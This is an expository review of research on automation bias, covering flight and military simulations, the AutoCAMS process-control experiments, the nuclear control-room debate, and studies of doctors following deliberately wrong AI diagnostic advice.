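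A confidence display can help a pilot judge whether a particular piece of advice is wrong, which an overall reliability figure cannot do. It also gives the pilot a reason to reconsider after acting, when people otherwise tend to continue what they have started. But the display helps only if the machine's confidence is low when its advice is wrong. If the confidence shown is high, pilots would be more likely to follow the wrong advice. Confidence information has also not improved overall accuracy in every task where researchers have tried it.

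### Choosing targets

Military researchers have found similar losses in tasks unrelated to flying. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people in a simulated battle decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. An aid either organised the relevant information or recommended a choice. When the aid was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 89% to 70%.

At the higher of the experiment's two reliability levels, wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information, just as commands did more damage than status displays in the icing task. At the lower level, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. This suggests that organising information without recommending an action is safer only when the information is mostly right.

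Newer experiments have replaced these purpose-built aids with what participants believe is AI. *Study*, a 2024 news item from the University of California, Merced, describes simulated drone strikes in which people first identified a target on their own and then heard a robot agree or disagree. The robot's responses were random. The experimenters had shown participants images of civilian victims and urged them to treat the task as real. Participants' accuracy fell from about 70% on their first choices to about 50% on their final ones.

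That fall of 20 points includes choices on which the robot happened to be right, so *L* on the wrong advice alone must have been larger. A pilot who follows bad icing advice feels the aircraft stall, but these participants never learned whether their choices were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing.

Military training may offer some protection against automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with members of the general public on a target-identification task. The cadets were less prone to the bias, although there was reason to expect the opposite, because officers may lack the technical knowledge to recognise the risks of AI. The comparison cannot show whether the difference came from their training or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

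Time pressure may not explain all these errors, because the evidence on its effect is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a 2008 study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and a 2022 study in which it made them depend less. People in a hurry have less time to check the machine's advice, but they can also have less time to read and use it. The effect may depend on whether following the advice is quicker than making the decision oneself.

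### How earlier false alarms change the response to a new one

A pilot who has seen ten false fire messages will probably respond differently to the eleventh. Researchers distinguish two kinds of dependence on a machine: compliance, which means acting when it gives a warning, and reliance, which means taking no action when it is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) reported two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. It proposed that false alarms reduce compliance and that missed events reduce reliance.

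One difficulty with this idea is that false alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, because a false alarm interrupts people while a miss may go unseen. If the two have different effects, it could simply be because people notice false alarms more.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended either to miss collisions or to give false alarms, and the experimenters made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the aid that tended to give false alarms. Their trust fell by a similar amount with both.

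The participants therefore learned something specific about each machine. When an aid seldom gives false alarms, its warnings are usually worth obeying, and obeying them is not a bias. But this habit also makes people more likely to obey the rare false alarm. Having fewer false alarms can still reduce the total number of commission errors. If people obey five of one aid's ten false alarms and another aid's only false alarm, they make five errors with the first aid and one with the second, even though their rate of commission errors per false alarm is higher with the second.

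The result also shows that trust questionnaires reveal little about behaviour, since equal falls in trust went with opposite patterns of use. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of how people use automated advice, found a correlation of 0.45 between rated trust and compliance, which leaves nearly 80% of the variance in compliance unexplained.

### What one false alarm per pilot can show

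Every pilot in the experiment obeyed the false fire message, but this does not show that pilots in general follow wrong instructions 100% of the time.

Testing only one situation is a bigger problem than testing few pilots. If 20 out of 20 people do the same thing, it is reasonably safe to infer that at least about 86% of similar people would do it in the same situation. Testing more pilots would make the estimate for that fire message more precise, but it would not show how pilots respond to a false fuel warning or a wrong heading.

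In Skitka's flight task, each student received six wrong directives, and about three quarters of the students followed some and rejected others. If each student had received only one, the experimenters could not have known whether 65% of the students always obeyed or all of them obeyed about 65% of the time.

A fire message is also an unusual instruction, because ignoring a real fire is so dangerous that obeying the message could be the right policy even if it is usually false. If, to take an invented example, ignoring a real fire were 20 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot who could not check further should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a real fire was more than one in 21, or about 5%. The pilots in the experiment could check further, however, and said afterwards that the message was not enough. The criticism of their decision is therefore that they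 shut the engine down without using the other five indicators.

Other experiments found lower rates, which also varied. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed wrong advice 68% of the time on the four trials that contained it, while an earlier study had found 85%. Skitka's follow-up with 144 students found 54%. Averaging these figures would not give a general rate either, because they come from different people, tasks and machines.

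Giving people many errors also has a drawback, because it teaches them what the aid's errors are like. Someone who made half of the 2,400 aircraft-conflict decisions with the 90% reliable aid would have received about 120 wrong recommendations, which is enough to estimate the effect of wrong advice on each person. But if false alarms reduce compliance, as the drone experiments indicate, this design will understate how readily people obey a machine that has hardly ever given a false alarm. Giving each pilot a single false alarm comes closer to that situation. It can show that nearly all pilots are capable of the error, but estimating how often they would make it requires many different false alarms, each given to people who have not had one before.

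### Crews, reminders and training

Aircraft normally have two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. Skitka's follow-up experiment tested this and three other possible remedies, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

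The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. Skitka had expected that a second person might make the pairs more vigilant, or might make them less vigilant through social loafing, in which people often put in less effort in a group than they do alone. The experiment cannot show whether loafing cancelled the benefit of a second person or whether the multiplication kept the co-pilots busy. The pairs also had no procedure that required one person to confirm the evidence before the other acted.

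The NASA researchers ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, who also made both kinds of error. Skitka notes that all the crews had two members, so the experiment could not show whether a lone pilot would have done worse. The evidence that a second person does not help therefore comes from research with students.

Half of the student teams also saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but it made no difference. The prompt appeared with correct and incorrect directives alike, so it did not show which ones to check, and it did not make checking any quicker. More recent evidence suggests that the effort required matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system when the correction took extra work.

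Skitka also varied the instructions given to the students before the flights. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second was told that they must. A third group was also told that they must verify the directives, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and of people's tendency to depend too much on automated aids. The table shows how many of the six wrong directives each group followed on average.

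| Instructions | Wrong directives followed |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The explanation appears to have worked where the order alone did not. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusion in their journal article, but found that the training did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense, because a trained person can check a directive when it arrives but has no such cue to check when the machine misses an event.

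The evidence that the explanation helped is weaker than it appears in the report. Skitka reports *F* = 12.80 for the difference between the three groups, but the averages and standard deviations in the same report give about 3.8, assuming 32 teams in each group, which is still statistically significant. On those figures, the students who received the explanation clearly did better than those merely told that they could verify, but not clearly better than those given the order alone, whose average lies between the other two. The order may have helped a little, and the explanation may have added less than it seems.

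Training helped the students, but even with the best version they followed 43% of the wrong directives. The same kind of training had no effect on the airline pilots in the parallel experiment. The students learned about these errors minutes after first using the aid, before they had formed habits. The pilots had years of experience with warnings that were usually right, and a short briefing may not be enough to outweigh that experience.

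### Accountability

People might also check more if they expected to answer for their decisions. In the flight task, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this directly in another experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

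The same approach failed with professional pilots in the 1998 experiment, where Mosier and colleagues found that varying what the pilots would have to account for made no significant difference. They then compared the pilots by how accountable they felt, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already described the same pattern in students and pilots.

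The manipulation may have added nothing because pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers. It is also possible that feeling accountable did not cause the checking. Mosier and colleagues found the link only after the experiment, by comparing pilots who differed in many ways. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If so, an airline could select for such pilots, but telling the others that they will be held responsible would not make them check more.

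## Why people do not check: process-control simulators and later AI studies

Holding people responsible for checking a machine makes sense only if they check it too little. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how operators monitor automated systems, objected that a missed failure does not show that the operator checked too little. Nobody can watch every instrument at once, so a sensible operator looks often at things that change often and only occasionally at a machine that rarely fails. If the machine fails between checks, the operator can miss the failure without having done anything wrong.

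How much checking is sensible depends on the effort it takes and the harm it prevents. Suppose that checking a diagnosis takes one minute and always reveals an error, that the machine is wrong once in 200 cases, and that acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour. Checking all 200 diagnoses takes 200 minutes and saves 60, so it is better not to check. If a wrong diagnosis wasted ten hours, the same checks would save 600 minutes and be worthwhile.

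Moray and Inagaki also thought that the word "complacent" blamed operators unfairly. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Accident investigators can easily overuse the word, because they start from cases that went wrong. According to the same article, British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined. That figure excludes the times when people behaved the same way and nothing went wrong.

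To answer the objection, researchers have to record how people check before anything goes wrong, and compare it with a standard that does not depend on the outcome. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated one possible standard, the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier research, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people grow used to a machine. This counts against complacency as the explanation for their poor performance.

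Such a calculation depends on the penalties the modeller assigns to a look and to a missed fault. As a simpler standard, researchers in Berlin used everything a person would have to look at to find out whether the machine was right.

### A simulated life-support plant

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits, while the operator watches for faults.

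When a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, a master alarm normally comes on. A decision aid then displays a diagnosis and, in most versions, a list of steps to take. The experimenters decided in advance which diagnoses would be wrong. The aid's full name includes the word "agent", but its mistakes were not produced by an AI system.

Before acting, the operator can compare the diagnosis with the plant's readings, such as tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. The operator then chooses a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand. The plant returns to normal if the diagnosis was right; otherwise the fault remains and the operator has to find the real cause. Throughout the session, the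 operator also has to write down a reading once a minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

Because the readings are hidden, the computer logs every check as a mouse click. Each fault has its own symptoms, so the experimenters could list the readings needed to confirm or reject a particular diagnosis. The checking score is the share of these readings that a person opens before ordering a repair. Someone who needs four readings and opens two of them scores 0.5.

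This score partly addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection. It measures checking on ordinary faults, when the aid is right, so people do not count as complacent just because they later missed an error. But the aid's reliability may not warrant a full check. In one of the group's experiments, the aid was wrong on one fault in 19, and ordering the wrong repair wasted about a minute. Checking every diagnosis would therefore have saved only about three seconds per fault on average, less than it takes to open and read several displays.

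Participants would have saved time overall by accepting every diagnosis. The reasons to check were that a wrong repair could do harm in a real spacecraft and that the experimenters had explicitly warned participants to check. A low score therefore shows that people checked less than the experimenters had asked. Whether it also shows complacency depends on how much weight one gives to the risk to an imaginary crew.

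### How much people checked

The group first described this method in full in a 2008 paper by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. All participants knew that the aid could fail, but only some saw wrong diagnoses during training. No group checked the diagnoses completely, though participants who had seen wrong ones in training checked more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the main session, 21% of participants followed it. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, most of those who followed it habitually accepted diagnoses without checking them properly.

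*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment from the same year in which a much larger share made the same error. Twenty-four engineering students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid and then worked with it for 100 minutes. The experimenters warned all of them that it might fail. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure those students knew about both.

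The main session contained 14 faults. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, did not report the tenth or the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. One student had not followed the instructions, so the analysis included only the other 23.

Training that included unreported faults helped students notice such faults later. Students who had this training opened about 19 readings a minute in the periods before a fault, when the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the main session, two of the 11 students with this training missed it (18%), compared with eight of the ten who had only heard a warning (80%). These groups are small. The difference had almost gone by the second unreported fault, which only 22% of the students without the training missed, apparently because they had learned from the first.

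But this training did not change how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The aid had just failed to report two faults, so these students had recent evidence that it was fallible. They apparently learned that it could miss faults, but not that it could misidentify them. Bahner and colleagues note that they found the reverse in an earlier study, where wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the plant more closely while the aid was silent.

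Distinguishing between an aid's functions in this way is reasonable, because a machine that misses some faults may still identify the others correctly. But experience with one function does not prepare a person for failures of another, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function.

The log also shows that the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less before the aid failed. On the first nine faults, they opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who rejected the diagnosis opened 89%. This difference is stronger evidence that too little checking causes commission errors than a missed failure alone would be. However, the six careful students and the 17 less careful ones may have differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the plant.

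About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the information they needed to reject it. The other three or four students had opened all of it.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Three or four people are too few to show why anyone would follow a diagnosis after opening the readings that contradict it. Manzey and colleagues studied this question in two further experiments with a revised version of AutoCAMS.

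In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen never had an aid. The other 42 had one of three versions in the second, third and fourth blocks. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a 19th.

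Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. Accuracy on that fault was therefore at most 57% with the aid and 93% without it, a loss when wrong (*L*) of at least 36 percentage points. On the other faults, students with the aid were right almost every time and students without it about 91% of the time, so the gain when right (*G*) was about nine points. These values give a break-even reliability of about 80%, as in Skitka's flight task, but they depend heavily on one fault and 14 unaided students. If two more of those students had got that fault wrong, *L* would have been about 21 points and the break-even reliability about 70%.

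The students checked much more thoroughly than those in the 2008 experiment. On average, they opened 93.5% of the readings needed to test a diagnosis, and this share stayed steady. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a sensible way to save effort, and Moray and Inagaki would probably have agreed.

Students also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the steps when a diagnosis required two readings, and 93.1% when it required three or four. They completed 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the plant and see how it responded. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip these adjustments.

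Yet 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Reading times suggest that the students who followed the diagnosis did not notice that the readings contradicted it. They moved through the readings at their usual speed, whereas students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when they reached the contradiction.

They might have noticed the contradiction and quickly decided to trust the aid, or they might not have noticed it. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues gave another 88 students the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what the readings had shown.

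Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. Only the fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

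Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can check information without paying attention to what they see. That is plausible, but the students were questioned just after the decision. The three who reported a normal nitrogen flow may have read it correctly and then misremembered it, because they had accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal flow. In either case, the mouse log recorded a complete check that did not help them. The airline pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire may also have misremembered what they saw.

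The table compares the three experiments for which detailed results are available.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

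The error rates differ widely even though the participants were all engineering students using versions of the same simulated plant. Part of the reason is that half of the students in the last experiment had already seen a wrong diagnosis earlier in the session. Among the 44 who had not, 20% followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. These students also had two practice sessions, while those in the other two experiments had one. Differences between the faults may explain some of the remaining variation. No single rate from AutoCAMS can therefore predict how often real plant operators would follow a wrong diagnosis.

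### What each remedy can change

People who do not open the readings need either a reason to look or an easier way to check. Seeing the machine fail can give them a reason. In the last experiment, 4.5% of the students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had not. The first group also opened more of the necessary readings throughout the session (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

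Participants' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it just as thoroughly. So an operator can come to trust a machine again without checking it less, at least over a couple of hours.

The result seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, all the students in these experiments had been warned that the aid could fail, and many still followed it. Experiencing a failure reduced their errors but did not eliminate them, and it helped only with the kind of failure they had experienced.

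Manzey and colleagues had also expected more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additional 15 correct diagnoses made people more careless.

Making a check easier should help people who skip it because of the effort. A display could show the relevant readings beside the diagnosis, or make the comparison that students had to make by adjusting the plant. But this would do little for people who opened every reading and failed to take it in. They might benefit from having to write down the readings, or make their own diagnosis, before seeing the machine's. These steps take time, and people could come to do them without thinking too. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test either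 step.

A person who sees a contradiction and still follows the machine has a different problem, deciding which source to believe. Telling that person to look again would be pointless. They need either the error rates of the aid and the instruments or a rule for what to do when the two disagree. Only one of the 11 students clearly belonged to this group. That fits Skitka's scenario experiments, where students who knew what each source showed had no general preference for the computer. Operators may knowingly discount the evidence more often where instruments are unreliable, because they then have good reason to doubt a reading.

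### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The students in AutoCAMS had known the plant for only a few days. Manzey and colleagues point out that real operators form their habits over months and years, while a laboratory has to produce the same effects within hours. Researchers have argued about whether such findings apply to experienced operators in real plants. Most of the debate has been about a related question, whether people cope worse with a machine's failure when the machine had been doing more of the work.

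The first AutoCAMS experiment with three versions of the aid gave some evidence that it does. Students whose aid carried out repairs identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other two versions, and they kept the oxygen level within its limits for longer. In the last block, all the students worked without an aid. Those who had carried out the repairs themselves controlled the plant better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs controlled it slightly worse.

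Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found a similar pattern. With more automation, people performed better in routine work and had a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and selected actions.

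Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the finding in 2020. They had tested licensed nuclear operators in full-scale control-room simulators, which reproduce a plant's behaviour in far more detail than a task like AutoCAMS, and did not find the trade-off. They concluded that a pattern from simple laboratory tasks might not hold in complex work. Possible reasons are that licensed operators have long training, work in crews, follow written procedures and have many sources of information besides one aid.

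Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The automation in the simulators was unsuitable, they argued, and the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation brought the usual benefit. They also criticised how the study measured operators' awareness of the plant's state, and thought it might have had too few participants to detect a difference. They added that some of the operators' own ratings did fit the effect.

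These objections weaken the evidence against the effect, but they do not show that it occurs in nuclear control rooms. If the study could not have detected the trade-off, its results leave the question open. The meta-analysis cannot settle it either, as long as researchers disagree about whether the kinds of experiments it pooled resemble work in a real plant.

The dispute is also about the difference between more and less automation, which is not the same as the loss from wrong advice. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions and 36% when it carried them out. These differences were not statistically significant, so comparing only the three versions would have suggested that automation did no harm on that fault. Comparing them with the unaided students showed a loss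 of at least 36 points. Even a sound study that found no trade-off among nuclear operators would therefore not prove that wrong advice leaves their decisions unharmed.

### When correcting an AI system takes extra work

In AutoCAMS, the effort was in checking whether the machine was right. People who review the output of AI systems may also have to put effort into correcting the errors they find. In the annotation experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this extra work made people less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

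This result has at least two possible explanations. Some participants may have noticed that a suggestion was wrong but left it to save themselves the trouble of correcting it. Others may have stopped looking for errors because finding one would only have made more work. Counting uncorrected suggestions is not enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require a record of what each person looked at, as in AutoCAMS, and questions about what they had noticed.

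When a reviewer knowingly leaves an error in place, making a correction as quick as an acceptance would help more than training in how AI systems fail or a clearer display of the evidence. If that is impossible, an employer could allow time for corrections so that careful reviewers do not fall behind.

A full check is also harder to define for many AI systems than for a simulated valve. The Berlin researchers could list two to four readings that would settle most diagnoses. A person who asks an AI system to summarise a long report has no such list, and may have to read the whole report to be sure the summary is right. Checking then takes almost as much effort as doing the work without the machine, and a person who checked every time would lose most of the machine's benefit.

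Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore also applies to AI systems. If correcting an error takes extra work and the reviewer does not suffer the consequences of leaving it, accepting a wrong suggestion may be sensible from the reviewer's point of view. The decision is still worse than it should be, but the cause is how the work is arranged.

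## Wrong AI advice in medical diagnosis

A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may harm a patient and be held responsible, so doctors have a stronger reason to catch a machine's mistakes than people who review annotations. They also have a better chance of catching them, because they know much more about diagnosis than the students in the AutoCAMS experiments knew about leaking valves. Several groups of researchers have given doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong to test how often they catch the mistakes.

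### Advice labelled as AI

Two early experiments used no working AI system. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but with less training. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received six right suggestions and two wrong ones, assigned at random.

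Radiologists diagnosed about 90% of cases correctly when the advice was correct and about 50% when it was wrong. The other doctors diagnosed about 75% and 38% correctly. These accuracies are estimates. Of the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice right, 28% got both wrong, and the rest got one right, which averages to about 50%. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice, which gives about 90%. The estimates for the other doctors come from the same calculation, with a difference of about 38 points.

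Because the wrong suggestions were chosen at random, both averages cover the same X-rays. If *U* is unaided accuracy on those X-rays, accuracy is *U* + *G* with right advice and *U* − *L* with wrong advice, so the 40-point gap equals *G* + *L*. The size of the loss depends on *U*. If radiologists without advice would have diagnosed 80% of the X-rays correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points, right advice raised it by 10, and the break-even reliability was 75%. If they would have diagnosed only 60% correctly, the loss was 10 points and the break-even reliability was 25%. The experiment had no unaided group, so either is possible.

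The gap also varied between X-rays. Most doctors got one fairly easy case right with either kind of advice. The gap was large on two cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

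| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. More experienced radiologists did clearly better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced then gave the correct rating less than half the time.

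These differences are harder to interpret than those in the X-ray experiment. Each radiologist's two scores come from different mammograms, so the difference may partly reflect how hard each set was to read. All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so this experiment also did not measure how accurate the radiologists were without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

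### A randomised trial with ChatGPT

By 2025, doctors could discuss a whole case with a language model, a program that generates text in response to questions. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described their plan for a trial of what happens when such a model gives wrong advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

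The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, or ignore them and use conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unmodified, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration entry, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

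Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of their top-ranked diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

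A single wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than the difference between these averages, because half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were right. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed-advice group averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the group with error-free advice. But the groups may have differed on the unaltered cases too, because a physician who noticed one error might have begun to doubt the correct recommendations.

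Physicians gave worse answers when the model was wrong than when it was right, even though they had completed 20 hours of training and were free to ignore its recommendations. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

### Whether the effect is special to machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that this result resembles the known effect of any false information. For example, a misleading remark in a referral letter can also push a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis, though that isn't automation bias.

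The trial cannot resolve the objection, because it compared wrong advice from a machine with right advice from the same machine. It shows that the content of the advice mattered. To test whether it also mattered that the advice came from a machine, researchers would need two more groups, one given no advice and one given the same advice by a person.

Scores from physicians without ChatGPT would show how much of the 23-point difference arose because flawed recommendations lowered accuracy, rather than because correct ones raised it. If physicians would have scored 74% on the three altered cases without ChatGPT, flawed recommendations lowered their scores by 12 points, to about 62%, and correct ones raised them by 11. If they would have scored 84%, flawed recommendations account for nearly all of the difference.

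The 74% comes from an earlier trial with GPT-4, in which unaided doctors achieved that score on different cases. Lifespan Research Institute's *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that doctors who could use the model scored 76%, while the model alone reached a median of 92%. The earlier trial cannot replace a missing control group, but it gives some reason to expect both a modest unaided score and a small gain from right advice. A small gain would mean that the loss from wrong advice makes up a larger part of the difference.

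Gaube and colleagues tested the objection directly by giving doctors the same advice about X-rays, some of it wrong, and labelling it as coming from either AI or a human colleague. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group of doctors. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they did not follow it less. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the experiment was too imprecise to exclude a difference of about ten points on the cases with wrong advice.

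But varying the label tests only the effect of who doctors believe gave the advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. An automated system may present advice on every case before the doctor has looked at it. Even if doctors are equally likely to believe wrong advice from either source, they could make more errors with the machine because its advice reaches them earlier and more often.

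### Warnings about particular answers

A remedy may work whether or not the effect is specific to machine advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians who had AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them.

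One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. Each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from the average of three language models from different families. This group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A traffic light shows a doctor which recommendations to check, whereas the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment came with every directive. The same physicians received both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

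The warnings might work less well on errors that a model makes by itself. The researchers inserted the study's errors deliberately, and other language models may have recognised many of them easily. A case that misleads one model may well mislead others trained on similar material, and the wrong recommendation would then get a green light.

### Cancers that a commercial system missed

Both trials judged physicians by their answers, which do not show whether they had stopped looking for information themselves. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to examine this. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system made by Lunit, which gave each marked area a suspicion score.

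The system's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen the cases to include many of them. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. For the cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. The same people read the same cases with and without the system. The loss of 32 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 25 points in the 2004 experiment with unmarked cancers, although the software and the readers were different.

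The false marks did no measurable harm. On the cases with false marks, median specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly judged healthy) rose from 21% to 39% with the AI system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they worked alone. Only two did so with the AI system, even though it displayed three marks. The marks' low scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100) may have reassured the readers.

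Some of the 32-point loss may also have come from the readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern in another set with many cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%.

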